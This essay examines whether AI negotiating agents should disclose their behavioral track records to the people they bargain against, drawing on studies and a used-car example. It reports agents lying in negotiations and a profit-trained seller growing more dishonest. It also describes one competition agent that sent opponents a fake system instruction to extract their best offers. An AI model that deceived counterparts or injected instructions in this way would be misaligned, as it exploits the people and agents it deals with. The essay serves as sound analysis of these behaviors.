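# Should AI agents disclose their behavioral track records to the people they negotiate against?

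## What the person across the table does not know

AI agents, systems that make offers, reply and reach agreements on someone's behalf, have begun to haggle with people over money. The car trade adopted them early. CarEdge, whose agent bargains with dealerships for car buyers, had handled more than 100,000 negotiations with human staff by May 2026, according to CDG News' *First publicly known agent-to-agent car deal goes down in Salt Lake City* (2026). The general manager of a Subaru dealership in Salt Lake City tried the agent on his own sales team without telling them, and they negotiated for four hours without realising they were writing to a machine. Dealers use agents too. Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026) describes a customer who mistook a dealer's AI for a salesman.

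People who face an agent like these can seldom find out how it has treated others, such as whether it tends to invent rival buyers or how often it has come down from an offer it called final. An agent's behavioral track record, or record for short, is the evidence of such behavior from earlier negotiations or from tests. The dispute is over whether the agent's side should show this record to the person the agent is bargaining with.

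Suppose a dealership has an AI agent answer enquiries and settle prices, and a buyer writes in about a used hatchback. The dealership won't accept less than $9,000, because a wholesaler will pay that much. The buyer would go up to $12,000, since beyond that a similar car across town is the better choice. These are their reservation prices, the worst price at which each would still rather deal than walk away. The $3,000 between them is the surplus. The dealership is the agent's principal, the party it bargains for, and the buyer is the counterpart, the person on the other side.

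At a price *p* the dealership gains *p* − 9,000 and the buyer gains 12,000 − *p*. The two gains always add up to $3,000, so once a deal is certain, the two sides are bargaining only over how to split that amount. A price of $10,500 gives each side $1,500. A price of $11,700 gives the dealership $2,700 and the buyer $300, which still leaves her better off than walking away. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) works through the same structure with a bag of rice and uses the even split as its yardstick. In a bargain this simple, the even split is also the Nash bargaining solution, the price that maximizes the product of the two gains.

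An information asymmetry exists when one party knows something relevant that the other does not. If the agent's side knew the buyer's $12,000 while she could only guess at the $9,000, then under standard theory the dealership would take most of the surplus, perhaps with a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $11,900. AI agents do not always behave as the theory predicts. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five off-the-shelf language models bargain against copies of themselves, the side that did not know the other's limit took 58 to 70 percent of the surplus, because it opened with aggressive offers and the better-informed side conceded. So an information asymmetry alone does not prove that the less-informed party lost money.

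### Five things the dealership could tell the buyer

Calls for "transparency" in AI bargaining run together several quite different disclosures. In the car case there are at least five:

1. that she is dealing with an AI (identity disclosure);
2. which model and version it is;
3. whom it serves and what its principal told it to pursue, such as the highest price or the quickest sale;
4. how it has behaved before, which is its record;
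5. its principal's reservation price, the $9,000.

Laws such as the EU's AI Act may oblige a firm to say that an AI is present, but *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that the person may still not know which AI system it is. Even knowing that would not tell her how it behaves. Jiaxin Pei, a Stanford researcher who studies negotiation between agents, would not trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase and would like firms to be more transparent about their use of AI (Stanford HAI, *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, 2025). Firms could grant that request without telling a buyer anything about the agent's habits.

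The model's name, the principal and the objective are declared, whereas the record comes from observing what the agent does. *AI Identity* (2026) bases its account of agent identity on this difference, with one layer for what an agent or its principal asserts, a second for what outside systems see the agent do, and a third for the degree of confidence that the two match. The dealership might sincerely state that it told its agent to seek a price fair to both sides, but only the record would show if the agent had told one customer in seven about a rival buyer who did not exist.

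Proposed agent IDs could include such evidence. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) defines an ID as, at minimum, a unique identifier for one running agent. An ID could also carry certifications or a system card, which is a developer's published report on a system's uses, tests and limits. The people and firms that deal with agents could demand more from IDs as agents take on harder work. Chan and colleagues would also let an ID link to prior incidents. That is closer to a track record, but it covers only failures serious enough for someone to report. A bargaining record would also have to cover ordinary cases, including those in which the agent told the truth.

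Someone can think that the dealership owes the buyer this record without thinking that it must also tell her its $9,000 reservation price. If she knew that price, she could offer $9,050, refuse to move, and get nearly all of the $3,000 surplus. The record helps her judge whether to believe the agent. If it shows that the agent often invents rival buyers, she can doubt the next one it mentions, but she is no closer to knowing what the dealership would accept.

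Lawyers already work with a similar line. Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1* requires a lawyer to be truthful towards the other side, but its comments say that, under the accepted conventions of negotiation, estimates of price and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement are not ordinarily statements of material fact. A lawyer can therefore guard the client's bottom line and still owe the opponent honesty. The analogy does not support a duty to disclose a track record, however. The same comments say that a lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer relevant facts, and they ordinarily allow even the principal's existence to stay undisclosed, except in cases of fraud. A duty to disclose a record would go beyond what the profession asks of its members, so it needs its own argument.

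Researchers who score honesty also distinguish silence from falsehood. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 4, on which an agent that withholds information without lying gets a 2 and one that lies outright gets a 0. In one of their trials, a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 misstated its costs twice while selling a cheap grocery item, and at one point named a price floor about a dollar above its real one. It could have kept its principal's secret just as well by declining to name a floor.

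A track record can still reveal a little private information. If it includes prices and shows that the agent usually settles 15 percent below its first ask, a buyer who sees an opening figure of $12,900 can expect to pay about $11,000. She still does not know the $9,000 figure, but she has a fair idea of where the agent tends to stop, which may be more useful to her. A record of how often the agent told the truth reveals much less about where it stops than a record of how far it lowered its price.

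### Whose record it is

"The agent's record" can mean the record of the underlying model across all its users, of the particular agent the dealership set up, or of the dealership itself. These records can support different conclusions.

Suppose that, in the hatchback example, the developer tested the model in 1,000 simulated bargains and it made up a rival buyer in 20 of them. The dealership then told the model to create urgency and trained it further on the dealership's own past sales. The resulting agent made up a rival buyer in 60 of its last 400 conversations with customers. The dealership also has a habit of adding $600 in fees when the customer comes in to sign. A buyer who saw only the developer's test result would put the risk of a made-up rival at 2 percent when it is 15 percent, and she would not learn about the fees.

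There is decent evidence that the first of these gaps is real. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, as a seller with its own profit as the only reward. Compared with the untrained model, it raised prices by 35 to 47 percent of the surplus, depending on the training method. On the hatchback that would be $1,050 to $1,410. Its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points, although nothing in the training rewarded deceit. Under one of the methods, the average price exceeded the buyer's reservation price, the most the goods were worth to them. The study covers only one small model with simulated counterparts, but it is enough to show that the model a customer meets may bargain rather differently from the base model that was tested.

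For that reason, an old certificate may not carry over to a retrained agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, people should be able to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. According to the paper, fine-tuning (further training of the kind just described) should trigger a new attestation, a statement by a third party or a technical system that a specific claim about the agent is true.

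In June 2026, *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer* (Hughes, 2026) reported that a car dealer's chatbot had offered to buy back a customer's vehicle, and that the dealer then revoked the offer as too generous. Judged on its offers alone, the chatbot would have looked like a pleasant opponent, but the customer needed to know whether the dealer, its principal, would honor them.

Records of principals already exist in the car trade, and AI agents help compile them. *Inside the Live AI Car Shopping Demo That Tested 100 Dealerships* (Digital Dealer, 2026), by CarEdge's chief executive, describes public grades for nearly 12,000 dealerships. About 60 percent have an A, and 10 percent have a D or an F. In a live demonstration, his agents asked 100 dealers for a full price, including fees. Within a day, 92 had replied and 33 had given the complete breakdown, but many of those breakdowns did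 not match the price advertised online. CarEdge sells bargaining help to buyers, so it has an interest in what the grades show. Still, the grades cover hidden fees, which neither the model's record nor the deployed agent's would reveal.

Technical proposals allow for these levels without choosing between them. The "agent card" in *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) can describe either the deployed agent or the system underneath it. The paper uses the analogy of an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the history of that one aircraft and can also lead to records for its type. It would let incidents be linked to a single instance, a user, one version of a system or all its versions. An instance is roughly one chat session, which is too narrow for the car buyer because her own session has no past. She needs the history of every session the dealership has run with the same model,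 training and instructions. Of the three records, this one describes her opponent most closely, but it will also be the shortest for a newly installed agent.

### What the agent's side may know about her

The dealership may have learned a good deal about the buyer before she sends her first message. QoreAI, a vendor, advises dealers to know each customer's full history, service record and equity position, which is the value of their current car minus what they still owe on it. This is a sales pitch, so it shows what vendors recommend, not what most dealers do. Still, dealers have a clear commercial reason to want this information. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) describes the most a consumer would pay as the seller's central unknown, and notes that browsing histories and past purchases carry some information about that figure but do not contain it.

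A seller can learn more from conversation. Alavi and Nozari had a language model shop for headphones on behalf of a described consumer, such as a consultant who flies a lot. Each description implied a maximum price between $50 and $500 without stating it. A second model then read only the transcript of the shopping conversation and guessed the maximum. Its guesses rose almost dollar for dollar with the intended figure and missed it by $48 on average. When the shopping model was given only a maximum price and told to keep it secret, the guesses rose by just 21 cents per dollar. A dealership that keeps its chat logs could try the same inference on its customers, but the buyers in the experiment were AI agents acting out written characters, so it does not establish that a person typing to a dealership reveals as much.

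The seller can also test its agent against simulated buyers thousands of times before it meets a real one. The buyer cannot practise against the agent. She also has no equivalent of the logs of ten Deep Blue games that Garry Kasparov wanted to see before any rematch, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997).

Experience won't make up for this lack of knowledge either. Fortune's *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025) observes that people buy a car every three to five years, while CarEdge's AI agent bargains constantly. That agent works for the buyer, so the salesperson is the one who knows less. Suppose instead that a dealership's agent invents a rival buyer in one bargain out of ten. Someone who buys a car every four years needs forty years to get through ten bargains, and even then has about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth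 power) of never having met the trick. By then the dealership will have replaced the agent many times. She might well not recognise the trick if she met it, since nobody tells her afterwards whether the rival existed. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experimental market among employees, found that people whose weaker agents got them worse deals did not notice.

Someone negotiating a single deal cannot see much of what a track record would contain. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) describes a test in which volunteers shopped for the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one Washington supermarket, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Each shopper saw one ordinary price, and only the seller could see all four. Instacart said its price tests were randomized and used no personal data,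 and soon ended them. Customers who cannot tell good treatment from bad cannot punish the bad by going elsewhere. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) examines this problem in markets where the seller is the expert.

### Why people disagree about showing it

Supporters of disclosure argue that a buyer cannot properly consent to bargain with an agent whose habits she has no way to learn. They also argue that the terms will be fairer if the side that has studied her lets her study it too. And they expect an agent's owner to tolerate less deceit once the next customer can read about it.

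One objection to disclosure is that the agent has a duty to its principal, and the dealership is paying for a good price, not for a better-prepared buyer. Disclosure could also breach confidentiality, because the evidence consists of other customers' bargains and of instructions that may contain private or commercially sensitive material. Finally, buyers could exploit what they learn. A buyer who knows that the agent takes $500 off after every second refusal will refuse twice, whatever she thinks of the price.

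## Measuring what people lose to an opponent they cannot study

The car buyer loses by not knowing the opposing agent's track record only if agents bargain differently and those differences affect the price. The cleanest evidence on both points comes from Project Deal, a week-long market that Anthropic ran among employees at its San Francisco office, because the better agents were assigned at random.

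### A market in which some people had weaker agents

Sixty-nine employees took part, each with $100 to spend. In December 2025 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should come across. Each employee's answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings in the office's chat channels, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without human involvement. The employees later handed over the actual goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

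Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus runs counted, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which run counted only after filling in a survey about all four.

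In the mixed runs, people with Opus closed about two more deals each than people with Haiku, and they got better prices. Anthropic compared prices for the same item across the four runs, allowing for which model acted on each side, and estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so having the better agent was worth roughly an eighth of the price. In one of the starker cases, a broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

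When an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. That $5.55 gap is more than double the $2.45 estimate, but the smaller number is safer to rely on because the two averages cover different mixes of goods. A few expensive items that happened to be sold between mismatched agents could widen the gap. Even $2.45 may be a little high as a measure of haggling skill, because the agents chose whom to deal with, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

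The employees seem not to have noticed. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 as fair to both sides, and Opus's deals averaged 4.05 while Haiku's averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance could easily produce that split, although with only 28 people the test could also have missed a modest ability to tell the agents apart. These people even had an advantage over ordinary customers, since they saw the results of all four runs.

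Project Deal cannot show what happens when a person bargains for herself, because agents negotiated on both sides. The participants were volunteers and colleagues, and no firm had tuned an agent for profit. The project also did not really test the effect of a missing track record, because an employee needed only the model's name to know whether she had the weaker agent.

A model's name is a weaker guide to how it will bargain when the models come from several companies. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts in 9,840 negotiations. Within one company's range, the stronger model took the larger share of the surplus, as in Project Deal. Between companies, the developer predicted the split better than capability did. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer took 40 percent on average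 with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen. The strongest Qwen model created plenty of value, but it kept only 27 percent when it sold to other companies' best models. A buyer who knew only that she faced a top model therefore could not infer that it would bargain hard.

Patience, meaning how heavily each agent's instructions penalized delay, had the largest influence on the split in that experiment. Both sides knew the setting, but a dealership would choose it privately, and the buyer would have to infer it from the agent's behavior.

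### When a person does the bargaining

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the buyer's situation. Students at the end of an MBA negotiation course negotiated against GPT-5, an OpenAI model. Each side knew only its own alternative to a deal, and the two could exchange messages for up to six rounds. Each side's score was its share of the surplus.

In a case called Main Street, the student sold a small property to GPT-5, and they negotiated only the price. The main analysis covers 68 sessions, balanced for who spoke first and for whether GPT-5 had extra software to track the other side and plan tactics. GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the surplus, leaving the students 39.7 percent. Its lead was statistically significant both with and without the software. With the same split of the $3,000 surplus in the hatchback example, the person would get $1,191, which is $309 less than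 an even share.

The $309 figure is rough. The students always played the seller, and the sessions between two humans used a different case, so the seller's position may account for part of the gap. The figure also measures what students lost by facing GPT-5, which may differ from what they lost by not knowing its record. A student who had studied forty of GPT-5's earlier bargains might have held out for more, or she might have lost just as much because GPT-5 was good at haggling. Main Street doesn't show which, since the students had no record to read.

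The students did better in a second case, a job offer with several terms to settle. Across 40 sessions they took 53.8 percent of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They had just been coached on this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 had its planning software throughout. So the students' clear loss came in haggling over a single price, which is what most car buyers do. Most car buyers also lack a semester of training, so they would probably do worse than the students, though PieArena did not test untrained people.

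AI models do not come out ahead in every comparison with people. *LLM Rationalis?*, a 2025 comparison of people with four language models, found that people adapted to the situation and read their opponent's position, while the models opened at the extremes of the possible range and stuck to fixed points regardless of their leverage. It also found that more capable models did not bargain better. PieArena offers some support for that finding, because GPT-5 came first and its successor, GPT-5.2, came third when models haggled with one another over price alone. But a rigid, extreme opening can be an advantage, at least against another AI. The less-informed side came out ahead this way in simulated bargains by Miceli-Barone and colleagues.

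Newer trials of people against agents add little evidence about who gets the money. Liang and Xu describe a 2026 experiment by Chen and Huang in which human retailers bargained with AI suppliers. The suppliers reproduced many of the patterns found in bargaining between humans, but their behavior was stable only when the researchers specified the minimum profit they should accept. The 60 percent figure for GPT-5 comes from one case, and GPT-5 is no longer a current model, so a person facing today's agents could lose more or less.

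### Agents that lie more, and agents that win more

Agents differ in how honestly they bargain. Zhu and colleagues also had 13 models negotiate with one another. A separate language model, which did not know whose transcript it was reading, scored how often each one lied. The lie rate was 11.3 percent for Grok-4 and 39.9 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

The lie rate also depends heavily on what the parties are negotiating. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 6.4 percent in negotiations with several terms and 46.8 percent when only the price was open. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23.3 to 50.4 percent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that when price is the only issue, most arguments rest on claims the other side cannot check, such as costs, urgency or a quote from elsewhere. A made-up rival buyer for a hatchback is one such claim. A record compiled from job negotiations would make o4-mini-high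 look close to honest and badly mislead someone buying a car.

The software around a model also changes its lie rate. With the planning software, Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 26.8 to 19.1 percent, while GPT-4.1's rose from 32.9 to 45.7 percent. This is another reason to want the record of the agent as the dealership runs it.

It would be natural to assume that the agents that lie most also take the most money. The link is weak. These are results for five of the models, averaged over all their opponents and cases:

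| Model | Average share of surplus | Lie rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 22.6% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 55.3% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.7% | 39.9% |
| Grok-3 | 49.7% | 16.1% |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 40.3% | 22.6% |

GPT-5 and ERNIE-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, had the same lie rate but finished at opposite ends of the ranking, a gap worth $537 on a $3,000 surplus. Across the negotiations with several terms, agents that lied more than their opponents tended to do better, but a difference of one standard deviation in lying went with only 1.9 percentage points of surplus, or $57 on the hatchback. That calculation left out price haggling, where lying might help more. Still, someone who read only the lie rates would have chosen GPT-5 as a milder opponent than Gemini 3 Pro, and would on average have got a worse deal.

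Lie rates depend on how a judge reads the transcript. Miceli-Barone and colleagues simulated bargains in which the judge at least knew both agents' true reservation prices, because the researchers had set them. They compared four conditions: both agents knew both prices, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. In every round, the two agents named a price and sent a message at the same time. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's ask, they traded at the midpoint. After six rounds without a deal, both got nothing.

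An agent that knew both prices rarely kept quiet about its own. The better-informed agents' average honesty scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26 across the five models, well below the 2 that an agent gets for merely withholding information. The main judge found that they mostly made misleading claims and seldom told outright lies. A second judge, from another developer, drew the line between the two differently and found more lies. The less-informed agents were somewhat trusting, averaging between 2.25 and 2.69 on a matching credulity scale, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to believe them.

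One of these bargains shows how hard it can be to catch misleading talk. A seller running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a reservation price of $1.29 and told the buyer that $1.95, or 51 percent more, was a "fair price". Fairness is a matter of opinion, so the buyer could not have proved the claim false, even by asking for evidence. A long enough record could help. If it showed that an agent had called its opening price fair in 300 earlier bargains and then settled for a quarter less in most of them, the next buyer would know that the agent's use of the word meant little.

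The misleading talk did not help the better-informed side, though, and the less-informed side still came out ahead. The less-informed side's opening offer went beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, compared with 5 to 7 percent when both agents knew everything. The better-informed side behaved as if it were content with any deal it knew to be possible. With GPT-5.2, the less-informed buyer lost about half its advantage when the agents could exchange only prices and not messages, so the seller's talk had not protected its price. These results all come from models bargaining with copies of themselves. By contrast, the seller that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained for profit became more dishonest and made more money, and a dealership has good reason to train its agent for profit.

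Results can also hide differences in conduct. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade colored chips. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value for every other color, between 10 cents and a dollar. If one player values blue at 20 cents and another values it at 90, both gain when the first sells blue chips for green. After 216 people had played, the researchers replayed the same starting positions with groups of language models and with groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs that estimate what the chips are worth to the others, update that estimate after each acceptance or refusal, and propose the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves.

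With three colors, the people achieved 59 percent of the largest possible gain and GPT-4o achieved 62 percent, but they traded differently. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, while GPT-4o often offered more than it requested, and the models it traded with readily accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and were often refused, but they achieved the most, between 74 and 80 percent depending on the number of colors.

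The three kinds of player in the experiment never played each other, so it does not show that aggressive agents would take the most from people. The Bayesian agents' result was their own group's total gain from trade, and none of it came at a human's expense. Against people who resent lopsided offers, the same program might have earned very little. The language models were also from 2024, and newer ones may bargain differently. Even so, GPT-4o and the human players would look the same in a record that listed only results, and someone about to bargain with one of them would want to know which makes concessions more easily.

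### Winning without leaving a bad impression

The buyer may not need a record if she can sense when an agent is working against her, and the largest collection of AI bargaining tactics suggests that she would catch the crude ones. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues invited people around the world to write instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with one another over a chair, a lease and the terms of a job. The competition involved over 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from their instructions. In Project Deal, by contrast, asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no measurable effect.

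Agents with warm instructions reached deals more often than cold ones, which earned them more overall in the lease and job negotiations. But when a negotiation ended in a deal, warm agents took less of the value and dominant agents took more. An agent called The Art of the Deal, whose author wanted "ruthless tactics", drove away so many opponents that it struggled to claim any value.

A person may not be free to leave a negotiation. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, who thinks warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will keep negotiating regardless. A buyer whose old car broke down that morning is in roughly that position.

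The agent that claimed the most value, Inject+Voss, tricked its opponents into revealing their best offers. It sent them what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from the opening one to the best and final, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. When an opponent then offered anything worse than its best, Inject+Voss asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" It ranked in the bottom 4 percent on opponents' ratings of the experience. Walsh points out that a person would probably recognise the request as improper. A record of bargains against other AI agents can therefore make an agent look more dangerous to humans than it is.

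The overall winner, NegoMate, casts more doubt on the idea that a buyer can look after herself. It prepared for every negotiation by working out its aims, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities. It reached a deal 81 percent of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed and the 97th for the impression it left. Another successful entry, Therapist 2.0, was told "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist" and ordered to use what it learned by listening to get "every drop of value" out of the deal.

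The opponents who were so pleased with NegoMate were AI agents. In another part of the competition, 259 people bargained with the submitted agents in 1,550 negotiations, and their impressions correlated moderately with those of AI opponents (r = 0.54). If people react to NegoMate as the agents did, customer ratings would be a poor substitute for a behavioral record. Star ratings are the easiest record for a dealership to publish, but in that case they would have been low for Inject+Voss and high for NegoMate.

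### A test for the agent at hand

These studies can't show whether the agent at a particular dealership has a record worth seeing. Someone deciding this can ask whether the agent behaves differently from others doing the same job, whether the difference changes the financial outcome, and whether the counterpart would fail to notice it without help. If any answer is no, the record probably won't help the counterpart much.

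A tester could check whether agents behave differently by sending the same 200 enquiries to the dealership's agent and to several competitors' agents, and counting how often each one invents a rival buyer. If they all do it in about 15 percent of bargains, a general warning that car-selling agents invent rival buyers would be as useful to the buyer as this agent's record, and would cost much less. PieArena's results suggest that such uniformity is unlikely, but they come from models negotiating business-school cases, and dealers may all buy the same product from one vendor.

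The financial loss is harder to measure, because an agent may invent rivals mainly when a buyer is already hesitating, and hesitant buyers may pay less anyway. The tester should therefore recruit buyers, assign each a reservation price, and randomly decide whether the agent may use the trick. Suppose the hatchback then sells for an average of $10,900 with the trick and $10,650 without it. The trick costs a buyer $250, or a twelfth of the surplus. The tester should also count lost deals, since a tactic that scares off buyers can harm both sides without raising the price.

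Noticing is the easiest of the three to test and has the least evidence. Project Deal's participants judged deals that agents had made for them, and people who haggle for themselves may well be more alert. After each trial, the tester can ask the buyers whether the rival existed and whether they think they paid more or less than other people did. If their answers are no better than guesses, they cannot protect themselves without help.

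Many habits will fail this test. An agent that takes two days to answer wastes the buyer's time, but she can see the delay herself. One Project Deal participant had his agent haggle as a cowboy down on his luck. The persona was obvious, and nothing in the results suggests it changed what anyone paid.

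## Predicting what disclosure will do to the price and the chance of a deal

A dealership that knows buyers will read its agent's record may change what it shows them and how the agent behaves. Economists have studied both reactions, mostly in markets where sellers know more about the goods than buyers do. Their theory supports disclosing how honest an agent has been much more than disclosing how stubborn it has been.

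### When buyers cannot tell honest agents from dishonest ones

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a market where car owners know whether their car is good or a "lemon", but buyers don't. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, and buyers offer even less.

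In his numerical example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only the owners of cars below quality 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. The same happens at every other price, so no one trades.

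Akerlof applied this to dishonesty. He argued that its cost includes the honest business that cheats drive out of the market, as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

The same thing can happen when the hidden quality is an agent's honesty. Suppose the hatchback is worth $12,000 to the buyer if the agent has described it correctly and $10,000 if the agent has misdescribed it, say by leaving out an accident. Three kinds of agent are equally common:

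| How often the agent misdescribes a car | Average worth of its cars to a buyer |
|---|---|
| Never | $12,000 |
| 25% of the time | $11,500 |
| 50% of the time | $11,000 |

A buyer who can't tell which kind she faces will pay up to the average of the three, $11,500. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the dealership can charge her that full amount. If the two sides split the surplus evenly instead, the price differences below would be half as large.

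At $11,500, the dealership with the honest agent gets $500 less than its cars are worth to the customer, and the one with the least honest agent gets $500 more. An honest dealership will accept this price if its only alternative is a wholesaler paying $9,000. But if honest dealerships could get $11,700 from a trade buyer who inspects the car, they would stop selling to the public. Those cars are worth $12,000 to the customer, so $300 of surplus would be lost on each one. The customer would be left with dealerships that use the two less honest kinds of agent, and would offer only $11,250.

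Dealerships have little reason to improve either. Akerlof pointed out that when buyers judge sellers by a market average, most of the reward for good quality goes to the whole group. Suppose one dealership in a hundred cuts its agent's misdescriptions from 50 to 10 percent. Its cars are now worth $800 more to buyers on average. Buyers can't see which agent has improved, so at best they offer all hundred dealerships $8 more per car.

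### Why the honest agent's owner would show its record

If each dealership can choose whether to show its agent's record, the honest agent's dealership will show it, because doing so raises its price from $11,500 to $12,000. Buyers then know that any agent without a published record is one of the other two kinds. These misdescribe 37.5 percent of cars on average, so buyers will pay $11,250. The middle agent's dealership can get $11,500 by showing its agent's record, so it does too. That leaves only the worst kind of agent, whose dealership gets $11,000 whether or not it publishes the record.

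Buyers come to read silence as bad news, so all but the worst sellers disclose. Economists call this unraveling. Grossman's (1981) *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* explains it with a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the box has no label, she concludes that it is empty. This works even when the seller has no competitors and will never meet the buyer again, which is when one would most expect the seller to mislead her.

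*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a short general proof that buyers who understand what sellers are doing will value every seller correctly if sellers can't lie. A seller can always report everything, so whatever he chooses to report must make buyers value his product at least as highly as the full truth would. No seller is therefore undervalued. These buyers are also right on average, so they can't overvalue some sellers without undervaluing others.

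In the hatchback example, unraveling leaves the average price at $11,500, with the three kinds of agent now selling cars at $12,000, $11,500 and $11,000. Buyers still gain because none of them overpays for a dishonest agent's cars and honest dealerships have a reason to stay in the market. A dealership that makes its agent more honest also keeps the whole reward, which is $20 a car for every percentage point it cuts from the agent's misdescription rate. Data from auctions and online marketplaces can help show whether real sellers earn anything like that from a good record.

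### Where unraveling stops

The argument depends on several assumptions, and AI agents may not meet them.

The buyer must be able to verify the record. If anyone can print a certificate showing no misdescriptions, the worst agent's dealership will print one too, and buyers will go back to paying everyone $11,500. Being honest doesn't make an agent believable. *Four Bridges* (2026) reports a game in which one AI agent knew which room was deadly and could warn the others. In the 79 runs where the informed agent was honest, about half of the 237 other agents expressed doubt about the warnings. Of the doubters, 44 percent entered the deadly room, compared with 21 percent of the rest. The players were all AI agents, so the figures are weak evidence of how much people would doubt, but any honest stranger has the same difficulty being believed.

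Sellers may also find easier ways to win trust than disclosure. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies the theory of Grossman and Milgrom to AI products and argues that, where many similar products compete, developers can attract users with flattery and signs of trustworthiness instead of evidence. An agent as likeable as NegoMate, which left a good impression on the opponents it beat, might sell many cars without disclosing its track record.

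Disclosure must also cost almost nothing. Suppose that compiling and certifying a record costs a dealership $300 per car sold. The dealership with the honest agent still gains by disclosing. The middle dealership would pay $300 to raise its price by only $250, from $11,250 to $11,500, so it stays silent. Buyers then can't tell it from the worst dealership, and both sell at $11,250.

Buyers must know that an agent has a record it could show. If half the agents of each kind are too new to have one, an agent that shows no record might be hiding it or might be new. By the same reasoning as before, the honest and middle agents with records still disclose them, but a car sold by an agent that shows no record now brings $11,375. The worst agent's dealership makes $375 more per car by hiding its record than by showing it, and a new agent that is perfectly honest sells each car for $625 less than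 it should.

The buyer must be able to tell if the dealership has left something out. In Milgrom's basic model, she can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom also considers buyers who can take in only a few facts, and finds that the salesman picks the most favorable ones. Suppose a dealership publishes five of its agent's 400 conversations, and all five are honest. If the agent misdescribes half the cars, the dealership still has about 200 honest conversations to choose from, so the five prove almost nothing. A count of misdescriptions across all 400 would fit on one line and be far more useful, if somebody independent did the counting.

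The last assumption is that buyers are skeptical enough, but experimental evidence suggests that many are not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a simple game in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback on their decisions, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders seemed to know this, since how much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

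Car buyers get hardly any such feedback. Suppose half of them assume that a silent dealership's agent has an average record and will pay $11,500, while the other half assume it has the worst record and will pay $11,000. The dealerships with the honest and middle agents still disclose. The dealership with the worst agent averages $11,250 by staying silent, and each trusting buyer overpays by $500. So the worst records stay hidden while better ones become public, much as in the experiment.

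Grossman asked what a duty to disclose would add to a law against lying. If all buyers are fully skeptical and the other assumptions hold, it adds nothing, because silent sellers already get the price they would get if they disclosed. If some buyers are too trusting, a duty to disclose costs the worst dealership $250 a car and protects those buyers, but only if they see the record and understand it.

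### A guarantee in place of a record

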